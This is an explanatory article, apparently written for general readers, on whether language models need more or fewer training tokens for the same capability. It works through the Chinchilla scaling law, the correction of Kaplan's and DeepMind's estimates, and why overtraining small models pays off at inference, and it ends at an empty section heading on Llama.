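# Whether language models came to need more or fewer training tokens for the same capability, from GPT-3 to 2025

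## What does it mean to need fewer tokens for the same capability?

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The language model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. Training is more data-efficient when it takes fewer tokens to produce the same capability.

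OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Four years later, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion, 52 times as many, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Yet researchers report that training became steadily more efficient over the same period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, surveyed the estimates in its Gradient Updates newsletter and concluded that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. In one of its examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

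Token counts can rise even as efficiency improves, because developers can use an efficiency gain to build a more capable model or a smaller one, and either may take more tokens. Distinguishing a change in efficiency from a change in token count requires a few definitions and one formula.

### Size, compute and loss

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Both are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has about 670 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

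Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate of it. To predict one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and with D training tokens

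C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, the product is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists. For the largest Llama 3 model, it is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times as much. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula is the number of active parameters.

The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. That is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Users care less about loss than about whether a model can answer questions or write code. Researchers measure those abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

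### The equal-loss curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The derivation assumes a single pass through the data (one epoch), so D is both the number of tokens processed and the number of unique tokens.

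In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in DeepMind's fit of this formula and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%, and halving that term takes 6.7 times as many tokens.

For a model with GPT-3's size and token count, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132, or about 2.009. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more tokens:

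| Parameters | Tokens for a loss of 2.009 | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 497 billion | 7.1 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| 13 billion | 5.7 trillion | 439 | 4.4 × 10²³ |

These models are hypothetical and assume DeepMind's data and methods rather than OpenAI's. The last row is also far beyond the 500 billion tokens where DeepMind's experiments stopped. The rows illustrate the general trade-off better than the exact amounts involved.

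All the combinations of model size and training tokens that reach the same loss form an equal-loss curve. On a graph with model size along the bottom and tokens up the side, the curve falls from upper left to lower right, steeply at first and then more gently. A model with fewer than about 6 billion parameters can't reach a loss of 2.009 with any number of tokens, because the size term alone is too large. Even an infinitely large model would need about 109 billion tokens to reach it. The combination that takes the least compute to train lies between these limits, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

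A developer who trains a 13-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, instead of a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion, has moved along the curve of model sizes and token counts that give the same capability. The developer uses 19 times as many tokens to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but training methods have not become better or worse at extracting capability from each token.

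An improvement in data, architecture or training method shifts the whole curve, so that a model of any given size reaches the same loss with fewer tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) expresses such shifts as "effective data" and "effective parameters". If an improvement doubles effective data, each token has the effect of two, and every token count in the table halves. If it doubles effective parameters instead, the saving depends on the model's size. By the formula above, the 175-billion-parameter model would then need 233 billion tokens, 22% fewer, while the 13-billion-parameter model would need 1.3 trillion, 76% fewer. The smaller model saves more because its size was limiting its performance more.

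### Four ways to count tokens

Discussions of data efficiency often run together four quantities.

Tokens per parameter, D/N, is the easiest measure to look up. It reflects how developers chose to balance data against model size, and doesn't by itself measure how much a model learned from each token. It is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because one can count either all the parameters or only the active ones. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of model sizes and datasets, puts DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter.

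The cleanest measure of learning per token is the number of tokens a model of a given size needs to reach a given loss, because fixing the size prevents a larger model from making up for less data. Researchers sometimes use a benchmark score instead of the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained for one trillion tokens, and finds that the one with a modified architecture reaches the ordinary one's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens.

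When people ask whether models need less data than they used to, they usually mean the number of training tokens needed to reach a fixed capability when model size can vary. That number depends on how the developer picks the size. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens, so a developer with compute to spare can always lower the number by building a bigger model.

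If the supply of text is the constraint, the number of unique human-written tokens matters, and it can be well below the number processed. GPT-3's training run made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but covered only 44% of its filtered web crawl, and the sizes of its sources imply that about 240 billion of its 300 billion tokens were distinct. Experiments with small datasets have reused text much more heavily. In *q0* (2026), models that made many passes over 100 million tokens matched the average benchmark accuracy of reference runs on 12 to 16 times as many. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures data efficiency by how much data a standard recipe would need to match the same performance, and estimates gains of 2.29 and 5.17 times at 200 million unique tokens for two recipes that use more compute. These methods reduce the amount of text needed but not the amount of processing.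 Machine-generated text complicates the count because tokens can be new without being human-written. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, describes a training corpus that mixes natural documents with rewritten and wholly synthetic ones.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a better recipe doubles effective data, halving the tokens needed to reach a loss of 2.009 at any fixed model size. If the developer also shrinks the model from 175 billion parameters to 13 billion, the tokens needed to reach that loss rise from 300 billion to about 2.9 trillion. Comparing only these totals would make data efficiency look more than nine times worse.

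### From compute savings to token savings

Most studies of efficiency report a compute multiplier, which is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result. Converting this multiplier into a token saving requires an assumption about model size.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so at a fixed model size, cutting tokens by some factor cuts compute by the same factor. The 30% token reduction in *Physics of Language Models* therefore cuts compute by a factor of about 1.4, ignoring any extra compute the modified architecture needs.

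The token saving is smaller if the developer also re-optimizes the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a recipe that needs k times less compute calls for a model √k times smaller and √k times fewer tokens. A hundredfold compute saving then becomes a tenfold token saving. The exponent varies a little between studies. In Meta's fit for Llama 3, optimal tokens grow as compute to the power 0.53, which would make the token saving about elevenfold.

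The square-root rule also assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same under the new recipe, which may not be true. In Ho and colleagues' framework, growth in compute efficiency is the sum of growth in effective parameters and growth in effective data. If an improvement acts only on effective data, a developer who trains compute-optimally keeps the model the same size and uses k times fewer tokens. If it acts only on effective parameters, the developer makes the model k times smaller and uses as many tokens as before. The √k figure corresponds to an even split. A compute multiplier of k is therefore consistent with any token saving from none to a factor of k.

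### Why loss is an imperfect stand-in for capability

The formula is written in terms of loss, while "the same capability" usually means the same benchmark score. Models with the same loss often have similar benchmark scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that loss predicted their task scores better than compute did. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against loss on the same held-out text and found that runs with different model sizes and different ways of stretching a dataset all fell on one curve.

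But the exceptions are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated or even got worse. Part of the difference comes from averaging. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports mean accuracy over five benchmarks, which hides irregular behavior on any one of them. Training choices can also weaken the link between loss and later performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that have the same size and token count and differ in only one training setting. The model with the lower loss sometimes did worse at reasoning tasks after further training.

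Two models on the equal-loss curve may still differ in capability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models outperformed smaller ones at almost identical loss. If that held generally, a small model trained for longer to match a larger model's loss would still be less capable. However, the experiments used simplified text and models close to the lowest possible loss, which the researchers could not reach with real large-scale data. Later comparisons across model sizes suggest that the effect is modest in ordinary training.

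The choice of text used to measure loss seems to matter more. When Yandex's engineers ranked their models by loss on held-out training documents, their score for agreement with benchmark results was only 42%. With validation text chosen for its relevance to the benchmarks, the score rose to between 87% and 94%. Benchmarks also have faults. MMLU scores fluctuated by two or three points between successive checkpoints in *Physics of Language Models*. Developers can also tune their data toward a popular test.

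Losses on different datasets are not comparable, because each kind of text has its own level of unpredictability and so its own E. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that the rate at which loss falls with scale also differs between datasets. A model trained on repetitive text can have a low loss but little capability. Measuring every model's loss on the same text avoids this problem, but the comparison can then depend on which text is used. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task. The RedPajama models looked better when the models were matched by their loss on C4 text, but the C4 models looked better when they were matched by their loss on computer code.

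Tokenizers cause a similar difficulty, because loss is an average per token and tokens differ in length. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, against 3.17 for Llama 2's. A model that predicted the same text equally well would see its loss rise from 2.0 to about 2.5 per token, because each token covers more text. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, which gives bits per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not neutral either, because untrained models get different scores depending on their vocabulary. Across versions of one network with 85 different tokenizers, the paper found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks.

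At those compression rates, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens would hold as much English as about 19 trillion Llama 2 tokens, so token counts slightly understate how much the training text grew from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

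## Why did the recommended number of tokens per parameter rise from about 2 to about 20?

The recommended ratio rose because researchers more accurately measured the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training tokens. Models had not become better or worse at learning from each token. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that most new compute should go into larger models, and OpenAI applied that conclusion to GPT-3, which had 1.7 training tokens per parameter. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded that size and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

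### OpenAI's case for larger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. Loss also fell quickly early in training and slowly later, so running a model until it stopped improving wasted compute. They estimated that reaching a given loss took the least compute with a large model stopped while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

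"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Under this rule, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by almost two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute.

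*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites this analysis as the reason for training larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio fell from 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 1.7 for the largest. The scaling law implied an even lower ratio. With the compute used to train the largest model, the optimum was roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters and only 100 to 170 billion tokens, depending on how one corrects for batch size (the number of tokens processed between adjustments to the model).

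Other developers also kept to about 300 billion training tokens while their models grew. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

These models were far larger than any in the experiments behind the law, and the 2020 paper contained a warning about extrapolating that far. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas eventually contradict each other, because if the number of tokens grows so slowly, the predicted loss falls below what that much data should allow. They estimated that this would happen at around 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training compute was already about a third of that FLOP estimate.

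### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with larger models and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

For the training-curve method, the researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and token count.

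The fixed-compute method used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, smaller models were trained on more tokens, so that every run used the same amount of compute. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, because loss was higher when models were too small or were so large that they were trained on too few tokens. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss.

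The formula method fitted L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses and calculated the optimum from the fitted constants.

| Estimate | Best size grows as compute to the power | Best token count grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| DeepMind, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepMind, fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepMind, formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

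When both exponents are 0.5, model size and training tokens grow at the same rate, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The training-curve method gives 8 billion tokens for a 400-million-parameter model, 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model and 3.7 trillion for a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3. These are all about 20 to 21 tokens per parameter. By this estimate, 175 billion parameters was the best size only for a developer with about 12 times GPT-3's training compute.

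The fixed-compute method gave similar exponents on two other datasets. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on C4, a filtered web crawl, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists nearly the same training compute for both models, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

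| Benchmark | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with five examples | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |

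Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and knowledge, and small or absent on common-sense tasks.

The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the ratio, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the proportions of the data sources. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain some of the test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its lower loss than to its benchmark scores. But in a smaller experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of the size DeepMind recommended also clearly beat one of the size OpenAI recommended.

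The loss formula helps explain why Gopher was inefficient. With the corrected constants from the previous section, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.132. Making the model larger reduces only the size term, which is the smaller of the two. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, so its predicted loss is 0.026 lower. To match that loss with only 300 billion tokens, DeepMind would have needed a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and about seven times Chinchilla's compute.

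### What went wrong in the 2020 estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for every model. When they measured a model's loss after, say, 5 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, and the loss was worse than in a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective than they were.

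Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They first reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one feature of the method at a time, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages, were:

| Setup, with corrections added in order | Best size grows as compute to the power | Best tokens per parameter across the compute range |
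|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of OpenAI's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they lowered by adjusting for batch size.

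The final layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in large models but about 90% in the smallest ones. Small models therefore seemed to be much smaller and use much less compute than they did, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

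Every model's learning rate warmed up over about 1.6 billion tokens. Some of the small models should have trained on fewer tokens than that in total, so they had to process extra tokens just to reach a useful learning rate. The batches were also too large for the small models. Each batch held half a million tokens, so the best small models would have received only a few hundred weight updates.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run made little difference to the recommended ratio. Decay lowers the loss but barely changes which model size is best, and Porian and colleagues reproduced DeepMind's result without any decay. DeepMind was therefore mostly wrong about what caused OpenAI's error, though its own recommendation was right.

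*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI counted parameters. They excluded the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because doing so gave cleaner trends. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a model like GPT-3, but they make up about half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters.

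Pearce and Song simulated what OpenAI would have found if DeepMind's law were true. They used DeepMind's formula to generate losses for 20 model sizes in OpenAI's range, and excluded the embeddings. The resulting exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

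The two papers differ on how much of the error came from counting. In Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections, counting the final layer closes less than half of the gap, and fixing warmup and tuning closes most of the rest. Pearce and Song's simulation could not reveal problems with warmup or tuning, because it started from losses without them. But in both accounts, the errors were large for tiny models and shrank as models grew. They made the smallest models appear to need hundreds of tokens per parameter or more, which tilted the fitted line, so it gave too few tokens per parameter when OpenAI extended it to GPT-3's scale.

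### Correcting DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's analysis also contained an error. Its training-curve and fixed-compute methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the constants from its formula method implied about 70. They recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from the positions and colors of points in one of DeepMind's graphs, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula.

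| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The main fault was that DeepMind averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the software searching for the best constants stopped too early. DeepMind confirmed this. The fault also explains why the paper reported such a narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

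The corrected formula gives a size exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues report that, by then, other researchers had used the faulty constants to estimate the best size for heavily used models, the carbon footprint of training and how soon developers would run out of text.

The ratio of about 20 has held up under further checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its model designs. Refitting the formula with either set of counts still gave about 20. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same number, the ratio changed but still did not vary with compute. When they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, the ratio rose or fell as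 compute grew. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, since it removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

The fixed-compute method also has weaknesses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that the parabola fits are systematically biased when the loss curves are asymmetric or the tested sizes are not centered on the lowest point. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a good approximation for DeepMind's data and methods, but the optimum can be different for others.

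### The combinations that match GPT-3

Of GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.009, limited size and limited data account for 0.191, called R below. Any combination of size and tokens that satisfies

A/N^α + B/D^β = R

matches GPT-3's predicted loss.

To find the combination that takes the least compute, consider making the model 1% larger and cutting tokens by 1%. Compute stays about the same. The size term falls by α percent of its value and the data term rises by β percent of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel out, so

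α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Since α and β are nearly equal, model size and training data should contribute about equally to the loss. The size term should be 0.098 and the data term 0.093, which corresponds to 41 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion tokens. GPT-3's size term is 0.059 and its data term is 0.132.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
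| Unlimited | 109 billion | near 0 | Unlimited |
| 1 trillion | 181 billion | 0.18 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| 41 billion (compute-optimal) | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 20 billion | 2.05 trillion | 103 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 13 billion | 5.7 trillion | 439 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 6.0 billion | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The first and last rows are the limits of the curve, found by setting one of the two terms to zero. With an infinitely large model, the data term can be as large as R, so the minimum number of tokens is (B/R)^(1/β). With unlimited data, the minimum model size is (A/R)^(1/α). That minimum size applies only to DeepMind's 2022 data and methods. Smaller models have since beaten GPT-3 on benchmarks, after improvements that shifted the whole curve.

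The formula also limits how many tokens a developer can save by building a larger model. At the compute-optimal point, the data term is α/(α + β) of R, while for an infinitely large model it is all of R. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the compute-optimal model uses

((α + β)/α)^(1/β)

times the minimum number of tokens. This factor is 7.1 with the corrected constants and 8.5 with DeepMind's original ones. It doesn't depend on the target loss, so it applies to much better models than GPT-3 as well.

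Most of that saving is impractical. Moving from the compute-optimal model to GPT-3's combination of parameters and tokens cuts tokens by a factor of 2.6 and raises compute by about 64%. Cutting tokens by another 40%, to 181 billion, would take a trillion-parameter model and more than three times GPT-3's compute.

### How precise are these numbers?

Some of the figures above change a lot when recalculated with DeepMind's original constants, even though those constants fit its experiments only slightly worse than the corrected ones do. The comparison below calculates GPT-3's predicted loss separately with each set of constants.

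| Constants | Compute-optimal combination | Tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model | Minimum tokens | Minimum parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 5.7 trillion | 109 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Original, unrounded | 20 billion parameters, 1.06 trillion tokens | 1.8 trillion | 125 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Original, rounded as published | 15 billion parameters, 1.18 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 138 billion | 1.4 billion |

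The minimum number of tokens is fairly stable, the compute-optimal number varies by about half, and the number for a 13-billion-parameter model varies fourfold. With the corrected constants, 13 billion parameters is only about twice the minimum size that could reach the target loss. The size term uses up 0.146 of the available 0.191, leaving 0.045 for the data term, so a small change in the target has a large effect. Raising the target loss by 0.01 cuts the requirement from 5.7 trillion tokens to 3.3 trillion, and lowering it by 0.01 increases the requirement to 11.3 trillion. For a 41-billion-parameter model, the same changes move the requirement from 0.78 trillion to 0.59 or 1.06 trillion.

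Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. GPT-3's training compute was about 100 times the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. For each set, they looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because standard software failed to find the best fit. But in a test with artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

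DeepMind's formula may also have the wrong shape. In it, doubling the tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' formula lets the benefit of more data depend on model size. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two. On one large collection of runs, its formula predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of DeepMind's, and the loss of longer runs with less than half. For the furthest extrapolations from the same data, it was only slightly better. If the benefit of more data does depend on model size, estimates for small models with very long runs are the most likely to change.

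These calculations are therefore useful for estimating the direction and rough size of the trade-off near 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate of 5.7 trillion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model is no more precise than "a few trillion", and even that is uncertain.

### More tokens, less compute

The Chinchilla correction raises the number of tokens needed for a given loss and lowers the compute, whichever set of constants is used. With the corrected constants, a developer who switches from GPT-3's combination of parameters and tokens to the compute-optimal one needs 2.6 times as many tokens and 39% less compute to reach GPT-3's predicted loss. With DeepMind's original, unrounded constants, the developer needs 3.5 times as many tokens and 58% less compute.

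Researchers who track compute efficiency can count this saving as progress, alongside gains from better architectures and optimizers. The same change looks like a step backward if they instead measure the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, even though a model of any given size still needed exactly as many as before.

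## Why are models now trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter?

Developers pay to train a model and then pay again each time someone uses it. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the cost of training. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss and costs more to train, but it is cheaper to run, so it costs less overall if it is used enough. Researchers call training past the compute-optimal point for a model's size "overtraining". Part of the reported rise in tokens per parameter comes from counting only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models.

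### When a smaller model pays for itself

Running a trained model takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, a third of the 6N needed in training. If a model processes S tokens over its working life, the total compute is

C ≈ 6ND + 2NS.

The previous section's equal-loss curve for GPT-3 includes a compute-optimal model with 41 billion parameters and a smaller one with 20 billion.

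| | 41 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.78 trillion | 2.05 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.92 × 10²³ | 2.46 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token served (FLOP) | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total after serving 10 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 5.4 × 10²² FLOP more to train but saves 4.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token served, so it breaks even after about 1.3 trillion tokens. A service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would reach that point in about four months. After 10 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used 36% less compute in total.

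An even smaller model has to serve more tokens before it saves compute overall. A 13-billion-parameter model needs 5.7 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, and it uses less total compute than the 20-billion-parameter model only after serving about 14 trillion tokens. These break-even points are uncertain because the scaling law is. With DeepMind's original constants, 20 billion parameters is already the size that takes the least compute to train, so the choice would be between still smaller models.

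Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the best model size for any target loss and any amount of use. A 1% smaller model cuts training and serving compute by 1% each. Adding 1% more training tokens raises only the training compute, which makes up 3D/(3D + S) of the total. At the optimum these effects balance, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/(3D)).

When nobody uses the model, S is zero and the equation reduces to the compute-optimal condition from the previous section. As S grows, the optimum shifts toward a smaller model with more training tokens. Sardana and colleagues proved that the equation has no general algebraic solution, so they solved it numerically. For GPT-3's predicted loss and the corrected constants, the solutions are:

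| Tokens served | Best size | Best number of training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 29 billion | 1.1 trillion | 39 | 1.04 |
| 10 trillion | 17 billion | 2.8 trillion | about 170 | 1.5 |
| 100 trillion | 11 billion | 10.6 trillion | nearly 1,000 | 3.6 |

Heavy use is therefore enough to justify training on hundreds of tokens per parameter, even if models still learn the same amount from each token. The last row is the least certain because it applies the formula far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments.

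Sardana and colleagues' examples use DeepMind's original constants, which overestimate how many training tokens a model needs. Their "Chinchilla-style" model with 70 billion parameters is trained on 4.26 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepMind used for the real Chinchilla. The examples are still useful for illustrating how training a smaller model on more tokens can save compute. To match the quality of their 30-billion-parameter baseline and process 5 trillion tokens in use, the model that needs the least total compute has 16.4 billion parameters and is trained on 3.27 trillion tokens. It uses 16% less compute than the baseline.

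The saving is much larger in dollars. Generating text uses hardware inefficiently because the model produces tokens one at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that processors reach 50% of their peak speed when training a model or reading prompts, but only 1% when generating answers. Under these assumptions, the cheapest model in the same example has 8.6 billion parameters and is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 per parameter. Using it lowers the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. A developer who generates text more efficiently would save less by shrinking the model.

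The calculation assumes that developers can predict demand before training, that demand doesn't depend on model size and that developers have as much training text as they want. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, strengthen the case for small models because they generate many more tokens per answer. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lists this and the surge in users that followed ChatGPT among the reasons why developers shrank their models after GPT-4.

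Training smaller models on more tokens has limits. Erdil expects small models to lose coherence over long contexts and to miss patterns needed for harder problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that larger models gain more capability from each generated token on hard, long tasks. Two models with the same loss may therefore need to generate different numbers of tokens to finish the same task, which the 2NS term doesn't account for.

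### From LLaMA to Llama 3

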